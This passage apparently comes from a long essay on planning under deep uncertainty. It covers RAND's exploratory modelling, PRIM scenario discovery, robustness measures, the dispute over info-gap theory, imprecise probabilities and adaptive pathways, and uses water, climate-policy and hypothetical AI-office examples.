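The idea came partly from arguments at RAND about combat simulations. While a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands in 1982, analysts who distrusted these simulations challenged their colleagues to predict the war. The colleagues declined, saying that the models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what insight could come from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. In 1991, Hodges argued in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* that nobody could ever check most combat models properly, but that analysts could still use them fruitfully.

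In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), RAND researcher Steven Bankes distinguished two uses of models. Analysts can combine what they know into one model and use it to predict. In exploratory modelling, they run the model under many plausible assumptions to see how the conclusions change. Each run shows only what would follow if its assumptions were true. A model that cannot predict the number of deaths in the next pandemic may still show that a testing service fails whenever it takes more than nine weeks to expand.

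### From one run to thousands

RDM uses exploratory modelling to improve a strategy in five steps:

1. Set out the decision in an XLRM table and build a model of how actions and outside factors produce results.
2. Choose a range for each uncertain factor and sample many futures from those ranges.
3. Run every strategy in every future and record where each one fails to meet the planner's standard.
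4. Look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
5. Revise the strategy to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

The planner stops when the remaining failures seem too implausible, or the repairs too expensive, to justify another round.

Running every combination of values is often impractical, so analysts use Latin hypercube sampling to spread a smaller number of runs across the ranges. To draw 200 futures, the analyst divides each factor's range into 200 equal slices and takes one value from each slice. The computer then shuffles each factor's values and assigns one to each future, so every slice of every range appears exactly once. Drawing 200 values at random from each range would miss about 37% of the slices.

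This sampling method spreads out the values of each factor but cannot cover all their combinations. Suppose a strategy fails only when three independent factors are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. One future in a thousand meets that condition, so a sample of 200 will probably include none. Analysts who suspect such a problem can add runs with all three factors in those ranges.

An analyst can sample a range evenly without believing that all its values are equally likely, just as an engineer can test a model bridge at ten wind speeds without thinking that all ten are equally common. The share of runs in which a strategy fails is therefore not its probability of failing. The analyst could lower that share by extending the ranges to include more mild futures, which would not make the strategy any safer.

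### Finding what the failures have in common

Suppose the health ministry tries out its testing service in 1,000 simulated pandemics that vary in five uncertain factors. These include the share of infections that are silent, from 0% to 100%, and the time the service takes to reach full size, from two to 12 weeks. The ministry counts a run as a failure if more than 50,000 people die, which happens in 200 runs.

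Scenario discovery is the search for a short description of those 200 futures. Analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a "box" containing all 1,000 runs. It then tests the effect of trimming a thin slice, such as 5% of the runs, from either end of each factor's range, and makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.

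For example, the 50 runs with the fewest silent infections might include one failure. Trimming them would leave 199 failures in 950 runs, or 20.9%. If the 50 runs in which the service grew fastest included five failures, trimming those instead would leave 195 in 950, or 20.5%. The algorithm would choose the first cut because it leaves a higher failure rate, then repeat the process on the remaining 950 runs. It is called "patient" because it makes many small cuts, each with little effect. Getting from 1,000 runs to 180 takes more than 30 cuts of 5% each.

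Suppose it arrives at a box of 180 runs in which more than 40% of infections are silent and the service takes more than nine weeks to reach full size. The service fails in 150 of them. Analysts judge such a box by two measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of all failures that the box contains: 150 out of 200, or 75%.
- **Density** is the share of runs in the box that are failures: 150 out of 180, or 83%, compared with 20% of all runs.

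A smaller box usually has a higher density but a lower coverage.

| Silent infections | Weeks to full size | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Over 20% | Over 7 | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |
| Over 40% | Over 9 | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Over 70% | Over 10 | 60 | 58 | 29% | 97% |

The best box depends on what the ministry would use it for. If the ministry could cheaply keep spare laboratories on standby, it might use the box of 400 runs, which contains nearly every failure. If it were deciding when to close schools, it would want fewer false alarms than this box gives, since 210 of the 400 runs are successes. Simplicity matters too, because officials can remember two conditions more easily than five.

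The box of 180 leaves out 50 failures. The analyst can apply the algorithm again to the other 820 runs, which might reveal a second cause, such as an unusually deadly virus. With enough factors to search, PRIM can also find a promising box by chance, so the analyst should check the box against a fresh set of runs. The limit of 50,000 deaths is a judgment, so the analyst should also see whether the conditions change much at 40,000 or 60,000.

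People can then add probabilities if they have them. The service fails in 83% of the runs inside the box and 6% of those outside it. If runs within each group are equally likely, someone who gives the box's two conditions a 5% chance of occurring together would put the overall chance of failure at about 10%, while someone who gives them a 40% chance would put it at about 37%. These two people only disagree about how likely the two conditions are to occur together, so they don't need to debate the probability of each of the 1,000 futures.

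The ministry cannot control how many infections are silent, but it can pay laboratories in advance so that the service grows faster. It would then test the improved service in the same 1,000 simulated pandemics and look for what the remaining failures have in common.

### A water plan and an insurance law

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California, wrote a long-range plan in 2005 to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not consider climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 futures that differed in six uncertain factors. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in almost 120 of the 200 futures.

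Scenario discovery traced the high costs to a combination of three factors: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less water soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. The plan did reasonably well unless all three happened.

The team then tried a version in which the agency compared supply and demand every five years and acted if the gap grew too large. That version failed in about 30 futures. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water in the near term cut this to 25, and the agency chose this option. A longer list of immediate improvements would have removed almost all the failures, but it looked harder to carry out, and nobody had good figures for its cost.

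If the revised plan fails only in futures where the old one also failed, it is less likely to fail whatever probabilities people give to the futures. But the drop from 120 failures to 25 does not mean that the chance of failure fell from 60% to 12.5%. According to the RAND team, the agency won support for the new plan even from customers who doubted climate change. These customers could see what would happen if the weather became drier without having to accept a climate forecast.

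In another case, running a model many times showed that a conclusion depended on a single assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a law under which the government shared insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors across thousands of model runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay uninsured property owners afterwards. Both agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. Lempert and colleagues point out that almost any other assumption would have reversed the agencies' conclusion.

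### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Economists generally regard a carbon tax as the most efficient way to reduce emissions, because it makes polluters pay for the damage they cause. In standard theory, adding a subsidy for clean technology is wasteful, because if the right tax does not persuade a company to switch, switching costs more than it is worth. *Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000), an early RDM study, examined when this reasoning fails. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still uses the question to demonstrate the method.

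The model is agent-based, meaning that it simulates many separate decision-makers, in this case producers that need energy. Each producer chooses between high-emission technology such as coal, medium-emission technology such as gas, and low-emission technology such as renewables. The low-emission technology starts at more than twice the price of the others. Producers have different preferences and do not know how well a new technology will suit them, so they ask others who have tried it. The technology's cost may also fall as more producers adopt it. Early adopters can therefore make it cheaper and better understood for everyone else without being paid for doing so, which a subsidy might correct.

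The study compared three strategies:

- **Tax only:** a tax of $100 per ton of carbon, which rises by 5% a year but returns to $100 if the world economy shrinks.
- **Subsidy only:** a payment of 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends once the technology has more than half the market, or after 15 years if it has not reached 20%.
- **Combined:** both the tax and the subsidy.

The model had more than 40 inputs. Robalino and Lempert had a computer search for combinations of input values that fitted the evidence, rather than sampling the ranges evenly. Each combination had to reproduce the energy mix of 1995 and current emissions, and no technology could go from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. The search found 1,611 such combinations, but their emissions over the following century ranged from about 1 billion to more than 30 billion tons a year.

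In a statistical analysis of the 1,611 combinations, the team identified four important influences on how widely low-emission technology would spread by 2045: how quickly its cost fell with use, how much producers learned from one another, how strongly they disliked risk, and how much their preferences varied. The team added a fifth factor, the damage from climate change. It then ran the strategies on a grid of values for these five factors, holding the others at their averages. For each strategy it calculated the regret, defined here as the shortfall in the value of world output from 1995 to 2045 compared with the best strategy in the same future.

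The tax alone did best when producers were much alike, learned little from one another and saw little fall in costs, as standard theory would suggest. When producers differed more, learned more from one another and saw costs fall further, the combined strategy did better, and chance events also caused less variation in output. The subsidy alone was never a viable response to climate change.

Risk aversion had a less obvious effect. The combined strategy did better when risk aversion was low or high, and the tax did better when it was moderate. Producers who don't mind risk will probably adopt the technology anyway, so a subsidy speeds them up cheaply. Very cautious producers may hold back for years after hearing about a few bad experiences. Persuading them costs more, but it can get adoption started.

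The team then asked what someone would have to believe to prefer each strategy. Someone who saw about a one-in-three chance that early adoption had important benefits for others had enough reason to favour the combined strategy. Those benefits did not have to be large. If producers were varied and cautious, the subsidy was worthwhile when costs fell by about 7% each time the number of units in use doubled. The team cites an estimate for gas turbines that implies a fall of about 34%.

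Since the grid varied only five factors, the computer next searched the full range of inputs for futures that contradicted the conclusion. Among about 5,000 futures, the only further cases in which the tax alone was better were those where producers did not learn from one another, where they learned little and had identical preferences, or where energy costs had no effect on economic growth. In some others, the results varied too much between runs to tell which strategy was better. Because the search targeted exceptions, it provides stronger evidence than 5,000 random runs would have.

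Robalino and Lempert call their model very crude. Its producers question one another at random, which is almost certainly not how information spreads in real industries, and the model cannot show how large a subsidy should be. A footnote adds that in the team's earlier work, climate damage depended on current emissions rather than on the carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere, and the results were less favourable to the combined strategy. Because the two versions differed in an equation, changing the inputs of either one would not have revealed this effect.

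### Whether several models solve the problem

The most important objection to RDM is that thousands of runs of one model explore only what that model contains. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues warn in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) that several hundred scenarios can seem to cover all the uncertainty. They think covering all of it is impossible for something as complex as the energy system, and that the most influential uncertainties may lie outside the model. For example, solar panels were largely absent from energy projections around 2000 and are now central to planning.

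They also calculate that if a system has 250 independent factors, there is about an even chance that at least one will end up more than three standard deviations from its average. For a single factor, the chance is about 0.3%. If a model includes 40 of the 250, the chance of such a surprise among the 210 it leaves out is still about 43%. Many of these surprises would not affect the plan, but running the model more times would not reveal the ones that did.

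Analysts can respond by using several models. Bankes's approach allows this, since an analyst can vary the equations as well as their inputs. The health ministry might test its service in one model where people mix at random, another where they mix mainly at home and work, and a third where they stay at home once deaths rise. If the service failed in about 10% of runs in the first two and 45% in the third, officials would know they needed to learn more about how people respond to danger.

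Agreement between models is less informative if they share assumptions. If all three of the ministry's models assume that people with symptoms will agree to a test, none of them can show what happens if people refuse because they would lose their wages. Using more models weakens the objection but does not remove it.

Elder and colleagues recommend testing the explanation for a result as well as the result itself. In one of their examples, a model shows 20–50% more onshore wind power being built when a policy protects investors from risk. The explanation is that lower risk reduces interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to finance. The percentage depends on the model, but bankers and historians of earlier subsidies can check the explanation without running the model. Elder and colleagues also favour simpler models because analysts can run them more often and understand them better,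 and because every added detail brings more uncertainty.

The case for subsidies partly passes this test. The argument for them is that early users benefit later ones without being paid for it. Robalino and Lempert compare their findings with those of Lawrence Goulder and Stephen Schneider, who had used a very different model of the American economy and found that a subsidy should accompany a carbon tax only when companies benefit from one another's research. The two models involve different kinds of benefit, but both support the general explanation that subsidies are useful when some people or companies benefit others without being paid. This agreement is better evidence for the explanation than more runs of either model would be, although it does not show how large the benefits are in practice.

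### Building simulations with language models

Using several models takes a lot of work, because somebody has to write each one. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this work by having a language model, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, turn plain-English descriptions into simulation programs. They tested it on two problems. In the first, a town profits from activities that pollute a lake, and the lake is irreversibly damaged if pollution passes a certain level. In the second, a wind-power company bids in an electricity market. They ran each case four times and asked for corrections until the program matched the problem they intended.

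The lake problem needed an average of 3.6 corrections per attempt and the electricity problem 2.8. When the researchers left many details out of the electricity description, the average rose to 6.1. The early programs for the lake contained serious mistakes. One produced the wrong distribution of natural pollution, and another gave the wrong level at which the lake would collapse. A program with such mistakes can run without any warning, so a planner would then test strategies in thousands of wrong futures.

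The researchers could catch the errors because they already knew the right answer. The lake problem is a standard exercise with a published program, which may have been in the language model's training data. They therefore chose the electricity problem as a harder test, but they had written a full description of it too. A ministry with a new problem would have nothing to compare the program with. Newer language models will probably make fewer coding mistakes, but someone will still have to judge whether the program describes the right problem.

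Pei and colleagues chose the Instant version partly because the more deliberate "Thinking" version kept adding elements that were not in the description. These additions were a problem in an experiment about matching a known answer, but they might be the most useful part of the output for planners worried about what their model leaves out. Planners could also ask for several rival models, though programs written by the same language model may share mistakes.

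Other researchers use language models to simulate people. Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026), in *WhatIf*, simulated 12,278 people at an outdoor university graduation ceremony during a disaster. A language model sets each person's destination and reason for going there, and an ordinary program moves them through the crowd. Planners can change an announcement or block an exit during the simulation, then ask simulated individuals why they ran the way they did.

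Five emergency planners tried the system on three evacuation scenarios. They compared courses of action, questioned some of their assumptions when the simulated crowd behaved unexpectedly, and found weaknesses in their plans that they had not noticed. These findings are about how useful the planners found the simulation. They do not show that a real crowd would behave the same way, and the researchers have tried the system in only one setting.

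Each run of a simulation of 12,278 people also covers only one future. If each person made ten decisions, testing a single evacuation plan in 1,000 futures would require the language model to make almost 123 million decisions. Li and colleagues kept the system fast by using a small model and calling it only when a person's situation changed, but they designed it for live discussion, not for runs on that scale.

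Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that such simulations encourage people to ask for predictions again. A policymaker describes a situation, reads a convincing story about what happens and judges whether it sounds right, instead of comparing many runs. Language models also tend to produce likely responses, so they may leave out the unusual behaviour that would make a plan fail. Chen does not test this argument with an experiment, and the planners who used *WhatIf* did compare alternatives. But *WhatIf* was designed to encourage comparison, which a simpler chat window might not do.

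Scenario discovery is also harder when language models simulate people. In the study of taxes and subsidies, risk aversion was a number, so the analysts could vary it and find the levels at which one strategy became better than another. A simulated person described in the instructions as "cautious" has no such number, and two language models may produce different behavior from the same word. Planners could treat the wording and the choice of language model as two more uncertain factors and sample several versions of each. If an evacuation plan works with one language model and fails with another, planners will need evidence from real evacuations before relying on either result.

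## Comparing strategies without agreed probabilities

Testing strategies in many futures produces a table of results, but somebody still has to choose a strategy. Suppose the director of the AI office has scored strategies A, B and C out of 100 in four futures. The scores are hypothetical, and each combines the office's measures of harm, workers' incomes and benefits.

| Strategy | Slow | Steady | Fast and safe | Fast and unsafe |
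|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plan for steady progress | 90 | 90 | 55 | 5 |
| B: heavy precaution | 45 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| C: mixture with a reserve | 70 | 70 | 60 | 30 |

The names of the futures describe the speed of AI progress, and companies' safeguards fail only in the fast and unsafe one.

A scores highest if progress is slow or steady, C if it is fast and safe, and B if it is fast and unsafe. If one strategy scored highest in every future, the director could choose it without knowing any probabilities, but none does. Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* points out that experts still disagree about how to choose even from a table about this small. At RAND, Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared several rival rules for making such choices by studying the axioms behind them.

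### Four measures and three winners

In the formulas below, R(x, s) is the score of strategy x in future s, and n is the number of futures.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | (1/n) Σₛ R(x, s) | 60 | 47.5 | 57.5 | A |
| Worst score | minₛ R(x, s) | 5 | 45 | 30 | B |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | maxₛ [max over all strategies y of R(y, s) − R(x, s)] | 40 | 45 | 20 | C |
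| Futures scoring at least 40 | Number of s with R(x, s) ≥ 40 | 3 | 4 | 3 | B |
| Futures scoring at least 60 | Number of s with R(x, s) ≥ 60 | 2 | 0 | 3 | C |
| Futures scoring at least 80 | Number of s with R(x, s) ≥ 80 | 2 | 0 | 0 | A |

The equal-weight average treats every future as equally likely, on the grounds that nobody has a reason to think one more likely than another. But the result depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. A scores 90 and C scores 70 whether progress is slow or steady. If the analyst had treated slow and steady progress as a single future, C would have won with an average of 53.3 to A's 50.

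Maximin means choosing the strategy whose worst score is highest. The mathematician Abraham Wald brought it into statistics in the 1940s. Only the worst scores count, so even if C scored 1,000 in the other three futures, the choice would still be B, because B's worst score is 45 and C's is 30. Cai (2025) says in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of climate-economy models, that maximin's recommendations are often too conservative.

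A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of each strategy's best and worst scores. The weight on the best score, between 0 and 1, represents the planner's optimism, so planners debate how optimistic to be instead of how likely each scenario is. The director would choose B with a weight below about 0.43, A with a weight above about 0.56, and C in between.

To calculate regret, the director finds the best score in each future (90, 90, 60 and 45) and subtracts each strategy's score from it. C's regrets are 20, 20, 0 and 15, so the director would lose at most 20 points by choosing C instead of another strategy on the list. A's largest regret is 40, in the fast and unsafe future, and B's is 45, when progress is slow. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Cai considers it less conservative than maximin, and economists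 have used it to decide how much to invest in agricultural research. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends it for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions.

A strategy's regret also depends on which other strategies are on the list. Suppose an adviser proposes spending the whole budget on emergency preparations, which would score 80 in the fast and unsafe future and 10 in each of the others. The best score in the fast and unsafe future is now 80 instead of 45, so C's largest regret rises to 50 and A's to 75. B's stays at 45, and the new strategy's is 80. Adding the proposal would make the director switch from C to B, even though the same rule ranks the proposal last.

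Counting the futures in which a strategy meets a standard avoids this problem, because the count for C does not depend on what else the office could do. But the count depends heavily on the standard. B alone meets the standard in the most futures when it is above 30 and up to 45, C when it is above 55 and up to 60, and A when it is above 70 and up to 90. At other standards, at least two strategies tie for the most. Counting also ignores how far a strategy falls short. Against a standard of 60, a score of 5 counts the same as a score of 59.

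If the office announced only that it had chosen "the robust strategy", that could mean A, B or C. A claim that C scores at least 60 in three of the four futures is much more useful, because a critic can ask why 60 is good enough and how C scores in the fourth.

### Why the measures disagree

In real studies the measures sometimes agree almost completely and sometimes hardly at all. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) explains this by breaking the calculation into three steps. The analyst first decides whether to use the scores themselves, turn them into regrets, or record only whether each one meets a standard. The analyst then selects futures, such as the worst one, the best one or all of them, and finally combines the selected results into one number, for example by averaging. Minimax regret, for instance, turns scores into regrets and selects the largest, so there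 is nothing left to combine.

The researchers compared ten measures in three cases: 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood-protection plans for the Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta. They recorded how often two measures ranked a pair of options in the same order.

| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
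|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Average and worst score | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst score and best score | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

The worst score and the average ranked Adelaide's plans differently so often because many of the plans never met demand in the worst future. These plans all had a worst score of zero, so maximin could not distinguish between them, although their averages differed. The choice of measure mattered much less in the Waas case. Measures tend to give similar rankings when the same options do better in most futures. Their rankings can differ more when each option is best in a different future, as in the AI office's table, where the average ranks the strategies A, C, B and the worst score ranks them B, C, A.

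These results suggest trying several measures before arguing about which is correct, since the choice may not affect the decision. If it does, McPhail and colleagues advise matching the measure to the problem. A city must not run out of water, so it makes sense to count the futures in which supply meets demand. A city worried about building an expensive desalination plant it may not need might measure regret by cost. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight planners will usually want to give to bad futures.

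### How wrong an estimate can be

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts with the planner's best estimate instead of a list of futures. It measures how wrong that estimate can be before a strategy's result falls below a required standard.

Suppose the director thinks the fast and unsafe future has a 10% chance but does not trust the figure. Let *p* be its true probability, and assume that the other three futures share the remainder equally. The expected scores are then:

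- A: 78.3 − 73.3*p*
- B: 48.3 − 3.3*p*
- C: 66.7 − 36.7*p*

The info-gap robustness of a strategy is the largest error *h* for which its expected score still meets the standard at every *p* within *h* of the estimate:

ĥ(x) = max {h : expected score of x at *p* ≥ standard, for every *p* with |*p* − 0.10| ≤ h}

If the standard is 50, A meets it until *p* reaches about 39%, so the estimate can be wrong by 29 percentage points. C meets it until *p* reaches about 45%, which allows an error of 35 points.

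| Required expected score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 35 points | 90 points | 49 points |
| 50 | 29 points | Fails even at 10% | 35 points |
| 60 | 15 points | Fails even at 10% | 8 points |

B is the most robust strategy if the office needs a score of 45, C if it needs 50 and A if it needs 60. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls this preference reversal. A planner who trusted the 10% estimate would choose A whatever score the office needed, because A has the highest expected score at that estimate (71). Ben-Haim considers this a fault of optimising under severe uncertainty, since the strategy that looks best may depend on the estimate being right.

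The theory's counterpart to robustness is opportuneness, which measures how wrong the estimate would have to be for an excellent result to become possible. If an expected score of 75 counts as excellent, A could reach it with a true probability about 5.5 percentage points lower than the estimate. B and C could not reach it at any probability. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to decide between strategies that are about equally robust.

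### The dispute over info-gap

Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has spent years criticising the theory. He argues that info-gap is maximin under another name, because the planner looks for the largest error at which even the worst case meets the standard. The more serious objection, in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, is that the method is inherently local. It starts from one estimate and searches outwards until it finds a failure, although it is meant for cases where that estimate is poor.

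An invented example shows how this could mislead a planner. A government estimates that human-level AI will arrive in 2032, but thinks any year from 2027 to 2060 is possible. A crash programme would meet the government's standard only if AI arrived between 2029 and 2035. A permanent programme would meet it in every year except 2034, when there would be a gap between its first and second budgets. The crash programme would still meet the standard if the estimate were wrong by up to three years, whereas the permanent programme could fail if it were wrong by two. Info-gap therefore ranks the crash programme higher, even though that programme succeeds in only seven of the 34 possible years and the permanent one succeeds in 33.

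Ben-Haim replies that maximin and info-gap serve different purposes. Maximin is used to assess how bad the worst case is, so the planner has to know the limits of what could happen. For some problems, such as predicting the effects of introducing a new species into an ecosystem, nobody knows those limits. Info-gap is used to measure how much error in an estimate a decision can tolerate. If it can tolerate a great deal, the planner can be confident even if the estimate is far off, while a very low tolerance is a useful warning not to be confident. Ben-Haim concludes that starting from an estimate does not make the theory local.

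The reply works for a strategy that can tolerate very large errors. B meets a standard of 45 whatever the probability of the fast and unsafe future, so the analysis's starting estimate of 10% no longer matters. The reply works less well for ranking strategies that tolerate only small errors. In the example of the two programmes, Ben-Haim could say that neither one year nor three is enough to justify confidence. But he would need some idea of how wrong AI forecasts can be, and a planner with the same information could test both programmes across the whole range of dates and find that the permanent one was better.

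McPhail and colleagues leave info-gap out of their comparison because it assesses robustness only around an expected future. They also object that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. Sniedovich (2022) later criticised specialists in deep uncertainty, including McPhail and colleagues, for mishandling both maximin and the local measure behind info-gap. For a planner, covering every plausible date or probability in the analysis matters more than whether info-gap counts as a kind of maximin.

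### Probabilities that come back unannounced

Info-gap and counting are both supposed to work without agreed probabilities, but Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that counting does. If a strategy that succeeds in three futures is better than one that succeeds in a single different future, that seems to be because the three together are more likely. In an influential 1972 paper, Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues measured the robustness of a first decision by the share of acceptable outcomes it left open. They acknowledged that this was equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and scoring the acceptable ones 1 and the rest 0.

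The objection applies only to some counts. C scores at least 60 wherever A does, and in the fast and safe future too, so no set of probabilities could make A more likely to succeed than C. But counting does depend on a hidden judgement about likelihood if the director compares C with spending everything on emergencies, which scores at least 60 only in the fast and unsafe future. C wins that count by three to one, but the emergency strategy is more likely to succeed if the fast and unsafe future has a probability above 50%.

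Planners can list the futures in which each strategy succeeds, as well as counting them. If one list contains every future on the other, planners don't need probabilities to choose between the strategies. Otherwise, they should state how likely the futures that appear on only one list would have to be to change the decision.

Ben-Haim also argues that robustness is often a good guide to the probability of success, even when nobody knows the probabilities. The simplest case is a choice between an option with a known result and a promising but uncertain one. If the known result is good enough, choosing it guarantees success. If it isn't, that option is certain to fail, so the uncertain one has at least as good a chance. B's result is nearly known, because it always scores between 45 and 50. An office that needs 45 is certain to get it from B, and an office that needs 55 is certain not to.

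When both results are uncertain, the argument needs further conditions, and Ben-Haim accepts that it does not always hold. He also cites evidence that foraging animals and investors use robust strategies in settings where competition would eliminate those who chose badly. This is weak support for using such strategies to prepare a government for advanced AI, because a government makes that decision only a few times and has no similar competition to correct its mistakes.

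### Using a range of probabilities

The director's advisers might agree only that the fast and unsafe future has a probability between 20% and 50%. Such a range is called an imprecise probability. The philosopher James Joyce argues that it can be the right response to poor evidence, not just a sign of indecision. If the data are incomplete or ambiguous, opinions based on them should be too, and anyone who chose 35% would be claiming knowledge that nobody has.

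A range of probabilities does not by itself determine which strategy is best. Under the earlier formulas, A has the highest expected score when *p* is below about 32%, and C does when *p* is between 32% and 55%. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases.

| Rule | What it selects | Result for 20–50% |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Any strategy that is best at some probability in the range | A or C |
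| Conservative | Only a strategy that is best at every probability in the range | None |
| MaxMinEU | The strategy whose lowest expected score is highest | C (48, against 47 for B and 42 for A) |
| Domain criterion | The strategy that is best over the largest share of the range | C (61%, against 39% for A) |
| Robust satisficing, standard of 50 | The strategy that meets the standard over the largest share of the range | C (85%, against 62% for A) |
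| Robust satisficing, standard of 60 | The same, with a higher standard | A (17%, against none for B or C) |

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the probabilities in the range to members of a committee. The liberal rule lets one member approve a strategy that all the others think is bad, and the conservative rule lets one member block a strategy that all the others think is best. MaxMinEU ranks strategies only by their expected utility at the probability where each does worst. Mogensen and Thorstad think a rule for choosing robust strategies should take into account how many members support each one, as the domain criterion and robust satisficing do.

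But saying that C meets the standard over 85% of the range gives every part of the range equal weight, which may also amount to assigning probabilities without saying so. The statistician Leonard Savage objected that a person who assigns probabilities to probabilities can always average them into one. If every value between 20% and 50% is equally likely to be right, a single probability of 35% for the fast and unsafe future replaces the range.

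Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply based on Joyce's view. If the range is the right opinion to have, no single number in it is the true one. Measuring a share of the range is then like counting votes, where nobody assumes that only one voter is right. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure this will persuade people, and they note that researchers in the field often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct number to find. The reply also doesn't work for someone who counts futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen. Most RDM studies count futures, so the objection is strongest against the usual form of the method.

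### Why settle for good enough

It is also unclear why a planner who values robustness should satisfice. Such a planner could instead use the domain criterion and choose the strategy that is best, rather than good enough, over as much of the range as possible.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing to describe people who examine options one at a time. Someone looking for a flat may sensibly take the first one that is good enough, because seeing every flat in the city would take too long. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this does not explain why the director should satisfice, since A, B and C are already side by side in a table.

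They find a better reason in voting theory. The domain criterion resembles an election in which each voter chooses one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. If 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone, the combination wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination, one with a larger subsidy, and their supporters divide equally, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins. This could easily happen in a policy analysis because a planner can divide almost any strategy into slightly different versions.

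Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Most supporters of one combination would also approve of the other, so adding the second combination to the ballot would not help the tax. Robust satisficing has this advantage only if the standard for an acceptable result stays the same when the list of strategies changes. RDM researchers commonly define an acceptable result as one with low regret, but regret depends on which strategies are on the list, as the emergency proposal showed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard. Lempert and his colleagues had defended regret by arguing that decision-makers do not want to look foolish later compared with the alternatives.

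A fixed standard is also better at identifying catastrophes. If every strategy scored 5 in some future, all of them would have zero regret there, and a planner who looked only at regret would see nothing wrong. Mogensen and Thorstad similarly argue that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

The voting argument shows that robust satisficing has an advantage over the domain criterion, but not that it is the best rule. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that other voting methods, with no standard of acceptability, might be better. The equal-weight average and maximin also avoid vote-splitting, because they score each strategy on its own results. Satisficing makes most sense when the standard matters for its own sake, as a city's need for water does. A standard of 60 for the AI office has no such basis unless the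 director can say what would go wrong at 59.

### Choosing a measure for the office

Thorstad, in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, suggests that people expect too much of methods such as RDM if they treat them as theories of what makes a decision right. He thinks these methods are heuristics, practical procedures for making reasonable decisions with limited knowledge. In his example, planners have to decide how high to build London's flood defences so that they last until 2100, although climate models cannot reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. RDM would let them compare different heights, notice designs they had missed and explain the choice to taxpayers, without settling whether minimax regret is the correct theory of rational choice.

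On this view, the director can use an imperfect measure but needs to guard against choosing one because it gives a convenient answer. For example, officials could set the standard at 80 if they favour A, or at 40 if they favour B. The office should therefore choose its measures and standards, and publish its reasons, before anyone calculates the scores. It can report the other measures afterwards so readers can see whether the choice affected the result.

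The director can also try to improve a strategy until the choice of measure matters less. C's main weakness is its score of 30 in the fast and unsafe future. If the office could raise this to 46 without lowering the other scores, C would have the highest average (61.5), the best worst-case score (46) and the smallest maximum regret (20). It would tie with B at a standard of 40 and still lead at 60, although A would remain the only strategy to reach 80 in any future. C's reserve might make this improvement possible if the office releases the money early enough.

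## Building plans that change when warning signs appear

Strategy C holds back £20 million until the AI office knows more. The reserve will be of little use unless the director decides beforehand which indicators to watch and what levels should release the money. Planners call these indicators signposts. A trigger is the level at which a prepared change of plan begins.

Assumption-based planning already uses signposts. In 2001 Warren Walker and two colleagues proposed a method that planners now call dynamic adaptive planning. It starts with a basic plan, protects it with shaping and hedging actions, and adds corrections to make later if the signposts call for them. Dutch water researchers developed adaptation pathways, which are maps of the orders in which a planner could use different actions. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues combined the two methods in 2013 and tried the result on the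 Rhine delta. The combined method has six steps:

1. Decide what the plan must achieve, and list actions that could achieve it.
2. For each action, find the conditions under which it would stop working.
3. Work out when those conditions might arrive in different futures.
4. Map which actions could take over from each one, and which switches would be impossible or very expensive.
5. Choose what to do now, preferring actions that leave good switches available.
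6. Choose signposts, and set each trigger early enough to complete the switch.

### A flood barrier with a known limit

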